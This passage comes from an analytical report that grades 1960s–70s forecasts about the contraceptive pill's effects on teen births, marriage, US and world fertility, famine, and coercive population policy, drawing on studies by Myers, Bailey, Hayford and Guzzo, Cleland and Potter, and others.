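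For events before age 19, the estimated effects of the pill were small and statistically insignificant. The effects of abortion were much larger:

| Event before age 19 | Abortion legal, minors need a parent's consent | Abortion legal, minors can consent |
|---|---|---|
| First birth | −2.8 points | −5.0 points |
| First marriage | −4.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Shotgun marriage | −3.2 points | −5.6 points |

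The model predicts that 16.2 percent of women without access to the pill or legal abortion would have had a child before 19. Relative to that baseline, the effects on births are reductions of 17 and 31 percent. Shotgun marriages fell by about as much as all marriages, which suggests that abortion delayed marriage mainly because women ended unplanned pregnancies that would once have led to weddings.

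Oddly, Myers found that women were 2.1 percentage points more likely to marry before 20 where the pill was legal but minors could not consent to it. Some may have married to get the pill, but that can't explain the small, statistically insignificant increases in marriage that Myers also found at some ages where single women could get it themselves.

Myers also reran Goldin and Katz's analysis of college graduates on their own data. With their dates, early access reduced marriage before 23 by 2.0 percentage points, and with hers the effect was practically zero.

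Myers argues that the pill, though reliable, had little effect on births because more teenagers had sex. In another government survey, the cohorts with more access to the pill started having sex younger. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 30 of every 100 teenagers are sexually active and 20 percent of them become pregnant in a year, which makes 6 pregnancies. If the pill cuts that risk to 12 percent but the number who are sexually active rises to 50, there are still 6 pregnancies.

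This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because it relies on trends across cohorts rather than a comparison of states. Feminism or changing manners could have produced the same trends. The economist Berk Özler, writing about the draft in the World Bank's *Power of the Pill or Power of Abortion?*, found the explanation plausible but "not completely persuasive". He added that the pill greatly reduced births within marriage, where there was no offsetting rise in sex. Myers's results are about when young women first married and gave birth, so they don't contradict forecasts that the pill would help wives limit their families.

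They also do not show that the pill never delayed motherhood. Women could travel for abortions before *Roe*, and women from out of state had 42 percent of the legal abortions performed in 1971. Myers therefore repeated the analysis on states that had legalized abortion early and states more than 500 miles from California, New York and Washington, D.C., where travel mattered less. In this group, being able to consent to the pill reduced births before 19 by 2.4 points, compared with 6.4 points for abortion. This was one of several subgroups she tried, and the pill result is just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. But it makes sense that the pill would matter more to a woman who could not easily get an abortion.

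Bailey's 2009 addendum contains contrary evidence. Women born before 1950 were 21 or older when states began to legalize abortion in 1970, so state abortion laws can't account for differences in their early births. Among these women, too, Bailey found fewer early births where the law gave early access to the pill, and the difference was larger than in her full sample. But this test relies on 12 states that, by her original dates, changed their laws before 1970, and the 2012 appendix moves six of them, including Maryland, Oklahoma and Utah, to 1971 or later. The test would have to be repeated with the new dates before it could be strong evidence against Myers, who reports that her own results are similar with Bailey and Guldi's revised dates.

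### When states change their laws in different years

Econometricians have since found a flaw in the standard regression for combining many states in one analysis. It uses states that have already changed their laws as part of the comparison group for states that change later, which is a problem when a law's effect grows or fades over time. *A Tale of Two Studies*, an article on the unintended effects of legal changes, warns that many older studies of state laws need reappraisal for this reason.

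In another made-up example, State A grants early legal access in 1965 and State B in 1972, and nothing else affects marriage. By 1976, State B's law has lowered early marriage by 6 percentage points. Over the same four years, early marriage in State A falls by another 4 points as the effect of its older law builds. An economist who uses State A as the comparison gets −6 − (−4) = −2, a third of the true effect. If early marriage in State A had fallen by 8 points, the estimate would have been +2, and State B's law would seem to have encouraged early marriage.

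Newer methods avoid this by comparing each state only with states that have not yet changed their laws, or with the last ones to do so. Deneault, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, applied two of these methods to women's education, using Myers's dates and census surveys from 2009 to 2019. In the standard regression, early access to the pill raised the share of women with a bachelor's degree by half a percentage point, close to what earlier studies had found. With the newer methods, there was no discernible effect. The change of method explains the difference, because the standard regression still showed an effect with Myers's dates.

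The dates mattered somewhat more in Lindo, Pineda-Torres and colleagues' *Legal Access to Reproductive Control Technology, Women's Education, and Earnings Approaching Retirement* (2020), which applied the standard method to a survey of older Americans. With the dates used by Bailey, Hershbein and Miller, being able to consent to the pill from ages 18 through 20 was associated with about 0.37 more years of education. With Myers's dates, the estimate was 0.20 years and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. With either set of dates, women with early access were more likely to hold a job covered by Social Security in their late twenties and early thirties.

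Deneault's results also cast some doubt on Myers's claim about abortion. In some of the tests, women's education in states that gave early access to abortion was already on a different path before those laws took effect. Deneault did not test marriage or births. Myers's estimates for abortion grew when she allowed for separate state trends, which is somewhat reassuring, but she used the older type of model, and its estimates for marriage and births need the same check.

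The newer methods often produce imprecise estimates. Deneault does not rule out an effect of the pill on education, and points out that if researchers have trouble working out what these laws allowed, young women at the time may not have known their rights. In that case the laws would have changed behavior less than the pill did. A finding that early legal access had little effect is therefore good evidence against large benefits from getting the pill at 18 instead of 21, but much weaker evidence against a forecast about the pill as a whole.

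## Forecasts of family size and unwanted births in the United States

The pill's most direct effect should have been on births, and demographers made numerical forecasts more often than clergy or journalists did. Around 1970, demographers disagreed about why the American population was growing so fast. Some thought couples were having more children than they wanted, so better contraception would slow growth. Others thought couples wanted large families, so no contraceptive would slow growth much.

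### The "perfect contraceptive" population

In *The "perfect contraceptive" population*, Bumpass and Westoff (1970) used a 1965 national survey of married women to ask what would happen if American women had only the births they wanted. Elliott, Landman and colleagues (1970), in *U.S. Population Growth and Family Planning*, a review written for Planned Parenthood, reported that 17 percent of births from 1960 to 1965 were unwanted by both spouses and 22 percent by at least one. Bumpass and Westoff took the average, 19 percent, or about 4.7 million births in six years. A third of births in poor and near-poor families were unwanted, compared with 15 percent in all other families.

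*Fertility Control—When?*, an article that discussed their paper, estimated that a "perfect contraceptive" population would have about 2.25 births per woman and no long-run growth. A rough check gives a similar number, since removing 19 percent of births from the 1965 total fertility rate of 2.91 leaves 2.36. Better timing would lower it further, because two-fifths of the wanted births had come earlier than the couple would have chosen, and a woman who waits may change her mind or become infertile.

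This calculation was hypothetical and came with an admission that perfect contraception was out of reach. C-Fam's *The Pursuit of the Unwanted, part 5*, a hostile account by an advocacy group, quotes the calculation's conclusion that eliminating unwanted births "could substantially reduce our future growth rate". But Westoff and Norman Ryder were later among the demographers who expected a society in which everyone used contraception and nearly all births were planned (Hayford and Guzzo 2016, *Fifty Years of Unintended Births*). In 1977 Westoff and Ryder also predicted that the fertility gap between more and less educated women would eventually close. Less educated women had the most unwanted births, so they had the most to gain from the pill.

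The demographers Kingsley Davis and Judith Blake, who were married to each other, thought preventing unwanted births would not be enough to stop population growth. Davis wrote in 1967 that eliminating unwanted births "would still leave an extremely high rate of multiplication". Blake argued in 1969 that most Americans wanted more than three children, and that the population would stop growing only if they wanted fewer. They had some evidence, since wives in a 1960 survey preferred 3.2 children on average.

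### What the Census Bureau projected

The Census Bureau took no side in this argument. Its 1967 projections for the year 2000 ranged from 280 million people, if women averaged 2.45 children, to 356 million, if they averaged 3.35.

Within three years, births had fallen so fast that only the lowest of these projections still fit. In August 1970 the bureau dropped the highest projection and added a lower one that assumed 2.11 children per woman, the replacement level. The new range was 266 to 321 million people. Some demographers had already gone further. That April, Donald Bogue told a group advising the bureau that "The era of zero population growth is nearly upon us". The same month, Frank Notestein said that better contraceptives and legal abortion might bring fertility below replacement, though he added that they might not.

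### How far the birth rate fell

The total fertility rate fell from 3.77 in 1957 to 3.65 in 1960, 2.91 in 1965, 2.48 in 1970, 2.01 in 1972 and 1.74 in 1976, according to the World Bank series that FRED publishes.

Only about 6 percent of the fall, 0.12 of 2.03 children, came between 1957 and 1960, before the FDA approved the pill as a contraceptive. The pill may have contributed even to this early drop, since some women were already taking Enovid for menstrual disorders.

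There is better evidence that birth rates could fall a long way without the pill. *The Great Recession's Baby-less Recovery*, by Buckles, Guldi and Schmidt, reports that the American general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) fell from 130 in 1900 to 76.3 in 1933, then climbed to 122.9 in 1957. Japan did not legalize the pill until 1999, but its fertility had fallen decades earlier, according to *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?*. By 1970 Japan had had a spell of below-replacement fertility, which Elliott and colleagues attribute to abortion on demand.

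In March 1972 a federal commission told President Nixon that the country would benefit from a gradual end to population growth. Its report, *Population and the American Future* (Commission on Population Growth and the American Future, 1972), recommended helping people avoid births they did not want. The total fertility rate dropped below replacement that year. It returned to about 2.1 in 1990 and 2007 but had fallen to 1.64 by 2020.

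Families did get smaller, although a yearly rate can also be low just because women are postponing births. Bailey (2009) reports in *Momma's Got the Pill* that among women who ever married, 42 percent of those born in 1930 had fewer than three children, compared with 66 percent of those born in 1950.

Davis and Blake were therefore wrong about the United States. Fertility fell below replacement without the taxes on children or limits on family size that some writers, Davis among them, had proposed. It also fell well below the 2.25 of the "perfect contraceptive" population, even though about 12 percent of births in the late 1970s were still unwanted. Without unwanted births, the 1976 rate would have been about 1.5. Better contraception alone can't explain a fall that large. Couples must also have postponed or given up births that couples in the early 1960s would have wanted.

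The Census Bureau's lowest 1967 projection of the population in 2000 was almost exactly right, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. The 2000 census counted 281.4 million people. The projection assumed 2.45 children per woman, whereas the total fertility rate was below 2.2 in every year after 1971. In later Census projections cited by the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, 0.3 more births per woman adds 43 million people in 60 years. The lower fertility should have left the population well below 280 million, but immigration rose far above its 1960s level and people lived longer.

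### The pill's share of the fall

Experts have attributed anywhere from all to very little of the decline in births to the pill. Westoff said in 1975 that better control of fertility explained the entire decline in births within marriage during the 1960s. Gary Becker concluded that the pill "has probably not been a major cause" of the decline.

Bailey tested the pill's effect by comparing states that banned contraceptive sales with others in the same region. By 1965, married women in the states with bans were 25 to 30 percent less likely to have ever used the pill, but by 1970, five years after *Griswold*, the difference had almost disappeared. Women in those states used condoms and diaphragms about as much as women elsewhere, which suggests that their lower use of the pill wasn't simply due to a stronger desire for children.

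Birth rates followed the same pattern. The gap between the two groups of states hardly changed from 1951 to 1957. By 1965 the states with bans had about 8 more births per 1,000 women of childbearing age than if the gap had stayed the same, and roughly half of that increase soon disappeared. The effect was largest among women aged 20 to 24, at about 18 births per 1,000, and close to zero among women over 35, few of whom took the pill. Bailey estimates that without the bans, births to married women in 1965 would have been 8 percent lower in those states and 4 percent lower nationally.

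This is good evidence that the pill reduced births. It does not show how much of the national decline the pill caused, because many women in the states with bans were taking it too. Bailey calculated that separately, and her figure of 40 percent is often misread.

The calculation concerns births per 1,000 married women, which fell from 163 in 1956 to 131 in 1966. It divides these births into planned births and contraceptive failures:

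Birth rate = (share trying to conceive × success rate) + (share able to conceive but not trying × failure rate)

In 1955, 5.6 percent of married women were trying to conceive, and Bailey assumes that 85 percent of them succeeded within a year. Another 65 percent were able to conceive but not trying. To bring the total to 163 births, 17.7 percent of this group must have become pregnant anyway. By 1965 only 2.9 percent of wives were trying. If the failure rate had stayed at 17.7 percent, Bailey calculates, there would have been 144 births per 1,000 in 1966. She therefore attributes 19 of the 32 lost births to changes in couples' behavior and the other 13, or about 40 percent, to fewer contraceptive failures. (The rounded inputs in her working paper actually give 142, which would make the share closer to a third.)

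The pill's share is 40 percent only if the pill caused the whole improvement in failure rates. The intrauterine device (IUD) also spread in the 1960s, and some couples may have used older methods more carefully, so the true share could be smaller. It could also be larger, because a reliable contraceptive may have led some couples to delay trying for a baby, which the calculation counts as a change in behavior. The figure covers only married women in the decade to 1966. After 1970 legal abortion also reduced births, and Myers's results suggest that among teenagers it mattered more than the pill.

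Westoff's claim now looks too strong, because fewer wives were trying to have a baby by 1965. Becker's looks too dismissive, because birth rates in Bailey's comparison of states closely followed access to the pill.

### Unwanted births fell by half, then stopped falling

Unwanted births had been falling for more than a decade when Westoff and Ryder published their forecast in 1977, but the decline was nearly over. Hayford and Guzzo combined ten national surveys covering 71,532 births since 1960. They classed unintended births as unwanted if the mother had not wanted any more children when she became pregnant, and as mistimed if she had wanted a child later.

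| Years of birth | Unwanted | Mistimed | All unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–64 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1965–69 | 20% | 24% | 44% |
| 1970–74 | 14% | 26% | 41% |
| 1975–79 | 12% | 25% | 37% |
| 1990–94 | 12% | 22% | 34% |
| 2005–09 | 14% | 23% | 38% |
| 2010–13 | 14% | 20% | 35% |

Unwanted births fell by half in 15 years, among women at every level of education. At that pace they would have disappeared around 1990, but the decline stopped. Mistimed births hardly changed in the pill's first two decades. This is odd, because young wives were the first to take the pill and could have used it to space their children. Hayford and Guzzo suggest that ideas about the right age for a first birth may have changed at the same time.

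The early figures are somewhat uncertain. The 1965 and 1970 surveys worded their questions differently, in a way that probably made some mistimed births look unwanted. They also left out women who had never married. Mothers may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they didn't want a child they now have. But adding unwanted and mistimed births together largely removes the wording problem, and that total also fell, from 50 to 37 percent.

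The reports published from individual surveys show the same stall. They put unwanted births at 13.1 percent of all births in the 1973 survey, 9.8 percent in 1982 and 13.8 percent in 2006 to 2010. The rise after 1982 may be partly noise. Buckles and colleagues warn that these surveys are poorly suited to tracking fine trends, because even mothers' average age fluctuates in them in ways it does not in the complete birth records. The evidence that unwanted births stopped falling is much clearer.

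The forecast that the gap between classes would close was wrong. In the 1973 survey, 7.4 percent of births to college graduates were unwanted, compared with 16.5 percent of births to women who had not finished high school. By 2006 to 2010 the figures were 4.0 and 23.2 percent, so the gap had grown from 9 percentage points to 19.

Part of that growth came from changes in who was in each group. Women without a high school education had 36 percent of all births in the early 1960s but 15 percent in 2010 to 2013, by which time they were probably a more disadvantaged group. In Hayford and Guzzo's combined data, the share of births that were unwanted was roughly stable after 1980 for both graduates and women who had not finished high school. The gap widened most clearly for unintended births as a whole, because graduates had fewer and fewer mistimed births.

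Hayford and Guzzo also compared women of the same age, race, marital status and number of children. They estimated that in the late 1970s a graduate's chance of having an unintended birth in a given month was about half that of a similar woman without a high school education, and by the late 1990s about a quarter. The gap then narrowed somewhat, but there was no sign of the convergence that Westoff and Ryder had predicted.

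Westoff and Ryder had evidence for their prediction, because they had found the gap narrowing between the 1965 and 1970 surveys. But when Hayford and Guzzo added later surveys, which included more young women, they found no narrowing even in the 1960s, so Westoff and Ryder may have extrapolated from a trend that did not exist.

### Why access did not close the gap

The forecasters assumed that less educated women had more unwanted births mainly because they lacked good contraception. Access then improved a great deal. In 1970 Congress created Title X, a program that funds family planning clinics for people with low incomes, and in 1972 it required Medicaid, the public health insurance program for the poor, to cover contraception. If access had been the main problem, the gap in unintended births between less and more educated women should have shrunk, but it widened from the 1980s on. Women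 interviewed about unintended births also rarely say that they weren't using contraception because of cost or access.

Hayford and Guzzo think differences in motivation matter more. A woman with a promising career can lose a lot of income by having a child at the wrong time, and the extra earnings women got from a college degree rose sharply in the 1980s. A woman in a low-paid job with irregular hours loses less. Graduates can also expect to be married and financially secure eventually, so they have a reason to wait. Many less educated women doubt that they ever will be.

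This explanation fits the timing, but the direct evidence for it is weak. Hayford and Guzzo cite research finding that differences in potential earnings did not explain why women with more education had fewer children. Many women are also ambivalent about becoming pregnant, which the surveys' categories don't capture well.

In 1969 Blake argued that publicly funded birth control was irrelevant to poor people because they wanted larger families. Oscar Harkavy and two colleagues replied that national surveys found no significant difference in the number of children that poor and better-off couples wanted. They added that when clinics offered low-income patients a choice, 85 to 90 percent chose the pill or an IUD. Blake was right that access would not be enough, but she went too far in calling it irrelevant. Unwanted births fell quickly among the least educated women in the 1960s and 1970s,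 which would be surprising if they had no use for better contraception.

### The decline since 2007

Unintended births have fallen again in recent years. Buckles and colleagues used survey answers to calculate how likely each birth in the national records was to be unintended, given the mother's characteristics. They estimate that the annual number of unintended births fell by nearly 323,000, or 22 percent, between 2007 and 2019, while intended births fell by 8.5 percent. The decline in unintended births accounts for 57 percent of the total drop. Their figures imply that unintended births went from about 34 percent of all births to about 30 percent, so the country is still far from the "perfect contraceptive" society.

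The method could mislead if, say, young unmarried mothers had become more likely to plan their births, though the results were similar when the researchers used different years of the survey. They attribute the decline most of all to less sex, but also to fewer women in the groups most likely to have unintended births and a shift to more effective contraceptives. That shift was mainly toward IUDs and other long-acting methods, which, unlike the pill, don't depend on a woman remembering to use them. Bogue had predicted in 1970 that longer-lasting and completely effective methods would replace the existing ones by 2000. Contraception did move in that direction, but more slowly than he predicted.

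### Grades

Bumpass and Westoff's calculation assumed perfect contraception, which never arrived, so this report grades it as a forecast that fertility would fall toward 2.25 as contraception improved. Notestein said only that fertility might fall below replacement, which made his forecast harder to prove wrong than the others. The Census Bureau didn't mention the pill, so its mechanism grade is for its assumption about births.

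| Forecast | Direction | Size | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumpass and Westoff: about 2.25 births per woman | Right | Fell further, to 1.74 in 1976 | Partly right; couples also tried for fewer children |
| Westoff and Ryder: nearly all births planned | Right only briefly; the decline stalled around 1980 | Wrong; about 30 percent still unintended in 2019 | Partly right |
| Westoff and Ryder: class differences close | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong; better access was not enough |
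| Davis and Blake: high growth unless people want fewer children | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right; motivation mattered |
| Census Bureau, 1967: 280 to 356 million people in 2000 | Right | Just inside the range | Wrong; fewer births and more immigrants |
| Notestein: fertility may fall below replacement | Right | Right | Partly right; contraception and abortion both contributed |

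## Forecasts of world population and famine

Many of the pill's supporters cared more about population growth in poor countries than about American families. Child deaths there fell steeply after the Second World War, while births stayed high. According to *Fertility Regulation* (Cleland and Potter, 2019), many populations in Asia and Latin America were growing fast enough by 1960 to double every 25 years. Some economists argued that countries with so many children to support would have too little left to invest in industry and farming. Other writers, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich in *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected mass starvation.

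### Hopes, warnings and targets

Many of the best-known statements on the subject were conditional, so they were not quite forecasts. Time's 1967 statement about hunger, want and ignorance applied only "if the pill can defuse the population explosion". The pill was a long way from doing so. About 5.7 million American women and 5 million women elsewhere were taking it, which was 1.5 percent of the world's 700 million women of childbearing age.

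Until that year the pill had seemed too expensive for poor countries and too hard to take on schedule, so planners had put their hopes in the IUD, which a doctor inserts once. Time was more hopeful about the pill because of reports that women who couldn't count could still take it correctly. In Pakistan, John Cobb, a doctor from Denver, had got dozens of women to take it correctly by starting them on the night of the new moon.

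The Saturday Evening Post reported in January 1966 that General William Draper, who led a campaign group called the Population Crisis Committee, expected hundreds of millions of people to starve within a decade if population kept growing faster than food production. He thought India might have a full-scale famine that year. He said that only massive birth control together with much more food could prevent "the greatest catastrophe of modern times".

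Governments and scientific bodies mostly set goals rather than making forecasts. In the early 1960s a panel of the National Academies called for "universal acceptance" of family planning and a five-to-seven-year push for better contraceptives, but did not predict what these would achieve. Several Asian governments set numerical targets. A government may set a target it only half expects to reach, so a missed target is weaker evidence of bad judgment than a failed forecast. India's target was the closest to a forecast, because the American ambassador, Chester Bowles, said the country expected to meet it.

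The targets below for India and Taiwan, and the first target for South Korea, come from the Post. The other targets come from Davis's 1967 *Science* article, *Population Policy*. The outcomes come from national statistics, except for Pakistan's, which is a United Nations estimate.

| Country | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| India | Cut the birth rate from 42 to 25 per 1,000 in ten years | About 34 in 1976; reached 25 around 2002 |
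| South Korea | Halve the birth rate in three years | Still about 31 per 1,000 in 1970; halved only in the 1980s |
| South Korea | Cut population growth to 1.2 percent a year by 1980 | About 1.6 percent in 1980 |
| Taiwan | Cut population growth from 3.2 to 1.8 percent a year | Above 2 percent in 1970; about 1.8 percent in the mid-1970s |
| Pakistan | Cut the birth rate from 50 to 40 per 1,000 by 1970 | Still above 40 in 1970 |

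Birth rates fell in India, South Korea and Taiwan, but usually much later than planned. India took about 36 years to achieve the reduction it had hoped to achieve in ten.

These programs relied mainly on the IUD, so their targets are little evidence of what people expected from the pill. India had opened a factory that could make 14,000 plastic loops a day, Korean doctors were fitting 15,000 women a month, and Taiwan planned to insert 600,000 loops by 1969. Pakistan paid doctors, patients and recruiters for each insertion. According to Cleland and Potter, the payments led to massive corruption, women with side effects got no medical help, and the program collapsed within a few years.

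### The famine that did not come

Draper's warning did not come true. Famines in the following decade, including those in Biafra, Ethiopia and Bangladesh, killed a few million people at most. India had a severe drought in 1966 and 1967, and large imports of American grain helped it avoid mass starvation.

Draper's warning was not literally false, because its condition was not met. Food production grew faster than population, mostly because new varieties of wheat and rice, fertilizer and irrigation raised yields. But Draper clearly thought the danger was real and near, so it is fair to judge him wrong about what was likely to happen.

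A more basic problem with his claim about birth control is that fewer births reduce the number of people to feed only slowly. If India had met its target, with the birth rate falling steadily from 42 to 25 per 1,000 people over ten years, there would have been an average of 8.5 fewer births per 1,000 people each year, or about 85 per 1,000 over the decade. India would then have ended the decade with roughly 8 percent fewer people, and the reduction would all have been in children under ten, who eat less than adults. That would have helped, but only more food could have saved hundreds of millions of people from starving by 1976.

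### The RAND panels

The RAND survey of 1964 was a more careful attempt to forecast world population. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer repeated questionnaires separately, so that nobody would defer to the most eminent or persuasive person in a room. Eighty-two people took part, and each panel returned an average of 14 or 15 questionnaires per round.

They reported the spread of answers as lower and upper quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers.

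| Year | Panel's median | United Nations estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 billion people | 4.8 billion |
| 2000 | 5.1 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2100 | About 8 billion | Passed 8 billion in 2022 |

The panel expected the world to add 2 billion people between 1963 and 2000, but it added about 2.9 billion. The Post did better with a standard projection of "over 6 billion" people by the end of the century.

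The middle half of the panel's estimates were all lower than a simple extrapolation of past growth. Gordon and Helmer were surprised by how confident the experts were that growth would soon begin to level off, and doubted that the experts would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two of discussion.

Part of the error seems to have come from pessimism about food. Most of the panel thought food shortages would limit the fall in death rates, and a minority expected famine. In one questionnaire, the panel put the world's annual death rate in 2050 at between 10 and 17 per 1,000 people. By 2000 the actual rate was already below 9. The panel therefore made a milder version of Draper's mistake, which helped make its population forecast too low.

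The science panel's early date for cheap, effective fertility control is harder to grade. Its median forecast was 1970, with quartiles of 1970 and 1983. The pill was already on sale in 1964, so the experts probably meant something cheap and available enough for poor countries. By 1976, 94 governments were directly supporting family planning services, which would put the arrival date between the quartiles. But in 1970 about a quarter of married women in Asia, and slightly more in Latin America and Africa, wanted to avoid or delay pregnancy and were not using contraception. On a stricter reading of "effective", the median was too early.

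The quartiles measure how much the experts disagreed with each other. A group can agree closely on a date even when each member is very unsure of it, so even a clear miss would not show that the individual experts were overconfident.

### Davis's objection

Davis was writing mainly about poor countries when he argued that preventing unwanted births would not stop population growth. Family planning lets couples have the number of children they want, and he saw no reason why their choices should add up to the number a country needs.

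He used Taiwan as his main example because planners considered it their best success. Taiwanese women who married and lived through their childbearing years typically had about 6.5 children, while surveys suggested that women wanted about 4.5. Perfect contraception would therefore cut births by almost a third. But with a life expectancy of 70, the population would still grow by nearly 3 percent a year and double in less than 25 years. Even if Taiwanese women came to want 3.4 children, the number that white American women considered ideal in 1966, the population would double in 41 years.

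Davis also doubted that the program deserved credit for Taiwan's falling birth rate. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 49 fell by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1951 to 1963, before the main campaign, and by 4.4 percent a year from 1964 to 1966. He accepted that the campaign might explain some of the faster decline, since births fell fastest in Taichung, where the campaign began. But fast economic growth and a shortage of urban housing could also have contributed. By the end of 1966, the campaign had fitted IUDs in only about 261,000 of Taiwan's 2.86 million women of childbearing age.

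The argument is sound but incomplete, and the failures in Pakistan and India gave it some support. Davis was wrong about how far people's wishes would change. He expected Taiwanese couples to want fewer children as the island modernized, but assumed they would end up wanting about as many as Americans did in the 1960s. Taiwan's total fertility rate was below two by 1985 and is now among the lowest in the world. The government never forced anyone to have a small family, and the decline did not require the hardships that Davis thought could reduce births, such as scarce housing and high unemployment, which he called a "catalogue of horrors".

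He had also suggested giving women equal pay, equal education and interests outside the home as a gentler way to change what people wanted, and this suggestion has held up much better than his forecast.

### Supply or desire?

Researchers have argued ever since about whether fertility falls because people can get contraceptives or because they want fewer children. In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett found that differences in the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in fertility between countries. He concluded that the supply of contraceptives had little effect on fertility.

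Pritchett's critics replied that programs can still matter when the correlation is this strong. In a made-up example, women in Country A want six children and have seven, and women in Country B want three and have four. Desired family size perfectly predicts which country has more births, yet preventing the one unwanted birth would cut B's fertility by a quarter. The critics also argued that women may not consider having a small family unless they have a practical way to limit births.

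Cleland and Potter take a middle position. They think that better child survival first makes parents want to limit births, and that government programs can then make birth rates fall sooner and faster. They conclude that couples' growing ability to avoid unwanted or badly timed births has mattered at least as much as falling demand for children. Between 1970 and 2015, the share of married women who wanted to avoid or delay pregnancy but were not using contraception fell to about 10 percent in both Asia and Latin America, from 24 percent and over 28 percent respectively.

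The best-known experiment on whether supplying contraceptives lowers fertility began in 1977 in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. In about half of the villages, trained local women visited married women at home every two weeks and offered them a choice of contraceptives. The other villages had only the ordinary government service. Fertility soon became roughly 15 to 25 percent lower in the visited villages, depending on the year and the analysis. This is good evidence that supply can matter even among very poor families. But as Pritchett stressed, the visits were far more intensive than most governments could afford. Women in the visited villages also continued to have several children each for years. Injections, which women did not have to remember every day, became more popular there than the pill.

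Kenya's history supports both sides. The government began a family planning program in 1967, but in the late 1970s only 17 percent of married women wanted no more children, and fertility was close to eight births per woman. In the 1980s a new president made the issue a priority. By 1989 half of married women wanted no more children, contraceptive use had more than doubled, and fertility had fallen to 6.7. Then money and attention moved to HIV. Contraceptive services got worse, the share of births that mothers called unwanted rose from 11 percent in 1998 to 21 percent in 2003, and fertility rose slightly. The program achieved little while couples wanted large families, but once they wanted smaller ones, poor services led to more unwanted births.

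Fertility can fall without a government program. European couples greatly reduced their fertility between about 1870 and 1930, mainly through withdrawal and abstinence. In Brazil, fertility fell from 6.2 births per woman in 1960 to 3.5 in 1986 under governments that did little to promote birth control. Brazilians bought pills from commercial outlets or paid doctors to sterilize them during caesarean deliveries.

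### How much of the change was the pill?

World fertility has halved since 1950, from 5.0 to 2.5 births per woman, so Time's hope for slower population growth was reasonable. But other methods accounted for most of the decline. Cleland and Potter report that, of all people using contraception in 2015, 30 percent relied on female sterilization, 21 percent on the IUD, 14 percent on the pill and 12 percent on condoms. About 63 percent of married women were using some method, so roughly 9 percent of married women were on the pill.

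These shares vary a lot by country. China had 60 percent of the world's IUD users, and in India sterilization accounted for about 70 percent of contraceptive use. The pill mattered much more in Bangladesh, where the government trained over 30,000 literate village women to bring pills and condoms to people's homes. Contraceptive use among married women there rose from 7 percent in 1975 to 62 percent in 2014, with pills and injections as the main methods, while fertility fell from 6.3 to 2.3 births per woman. Many commentators had doubted that this could happen in such a poor and largely illiterate country.

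Time was right that women didn't need to read or count to take the pill, but getting them to keep taking it was harder. In surveys from 19 countries, for most methods, about 40 percent of women who started had stopped within a year, compared with 13 percent for the IUD. Women who gave up the pill did so mainly because of side effects or health worries. The share who stopped within a year because they were dissatisfied ranged from 5 percent in Zimbabwe to 54 percent in Peru.

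The pill helped to slow population growth, but Time overstated its role. The pill did even less to prevent the famines people feared in the 1960s, since higher crop yields mattered more than smaller families.

### Paul VI's warning about governments

In *Humanae Vitae*, Paul VI asked who would stop public authorities from favoring the contraceptive methods they thought most effective, and even imposing them on everyone, if contraception became acceptable. He wrote only that they "may" do so, but under the rule for hedged forecasts this counts as a prediction that compulsion would become more common.

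India and China, the two most populous countries, both used coercion to limit births. India's government paid men to have vasectomies in the early 1970s. After Prime Minister Indira Gandhi began to rule by emergency decree in 1975, officials forced some people to be sterilized. Doctors performed about 8 million sterilizations in the year to March 1977, though nobody knows how many were involuntary. Gandhi lost the election that month, and the family planning program took many years to recover its reputation.

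China's coercion went further and lasted longer. Its one-child policy began in 1979 and soon became compulsory. Officials forced women to abort unauthorized pregnancies. From 1982 they required women with one child to have an IUD and couples with two or more to be sterilized. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilized an estimated 20 million people. The government later let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, and dropped the one-child limit in 2015.

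Paul VI was therefore right about the direction of events, and the scale of the compulsion justified his concern. But most governments did not follow India and China. Cleland and Potter write that most Asian programs kept contraceptive use voluntary in principle, though many applied heavy pressure. They treat Vietnam as a borderline case, where some local authorities fined couples for having too many children.

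Paul VI deserves credit for taking the danger of compulsory birth control seriously, but his forecast was less daring than it now looks, because others could see the danger too. Some countries had already sterilized criminals and people with mental disabilities against their will. The Post reported in 1966 that a White House conference panel feared this might be the last generation able to deal with population growth "on the basis of free choice". Davis wrote in November 1967, eight months before the encyclical, that India's new health minister hoped to make sterilization compulsory for people with a certain number of children.

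The pill had almost no direct part in any of this. Officials who want to force birth control on people need a method that a doctor can carry out once and an inspector can check, such as sterilization, an IUD or an abortion. A woman can simply stop taking a daily pill. (Gordon and Helmer did imagine a way around this, in a list of possible future weapons: secretly adding oral contraceptives to an enemy's water supply.)

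Indian officials were already running birth control clinics in the 1950s, before any woman could buy the pill, and China's leaders acted because they thought population growth threatened their economic plans. The pill may still have contributed indirectly, by making birth control respectable enough for governments to promote. The encyclical warned about contraception in general, and it was partly right about the mechanism, since the Indian and Chinese governments did impose the methods they found most effective, but it deserves no credit for the mechanism as a forecast about the pill.

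## Forecasts about marriage and divorce

Supporters of the pill expected it to make marriages happier by removing the fear of unwanted pregnancy. John Rock said in 1954 that an oral contraceptive would do more than any earlier discovery to make families happy and secure. By January 1966, according to The Saturday Evening Post, birth-control advocates were also predicting warmer relationships between parents and children. Some of the pill's promoters also said it would reduce divorce, but this forecast is hard to trace to a particular person or date.

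Robert Kistner, a gynecologist at Harvard and an early advocate of the pill, wrote in *Ladies' Home Journal* that many wives felt sexually liberated by the pill but "some husbands feel enslaved". He warned that men might become impotent if their wives took the dominant role in sex.

Spencer had no doubt that birth control would have "an enormous impact upon marriage in America", but he didn't say what the impact would be.

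### A missing forecast

None of these people said whether the pill would change the age at which Americans married. There was good reason to expect earlier marriage, since two students could now marry without having to support a baby. There was also some reason to expect later marriage, since couples would no longer need to marry before they could safely have sex.

The search covered only a few magazine articles and histories, plus one web query for predictions of earlier marriage and none for predictions of later marriage. Someone who read through the sociology journals and women's magazines of the 1960s might well find an example. Still, the best-known forecasters seem to have overlooked the question, perhaps because they thought of the pill as something for married women.

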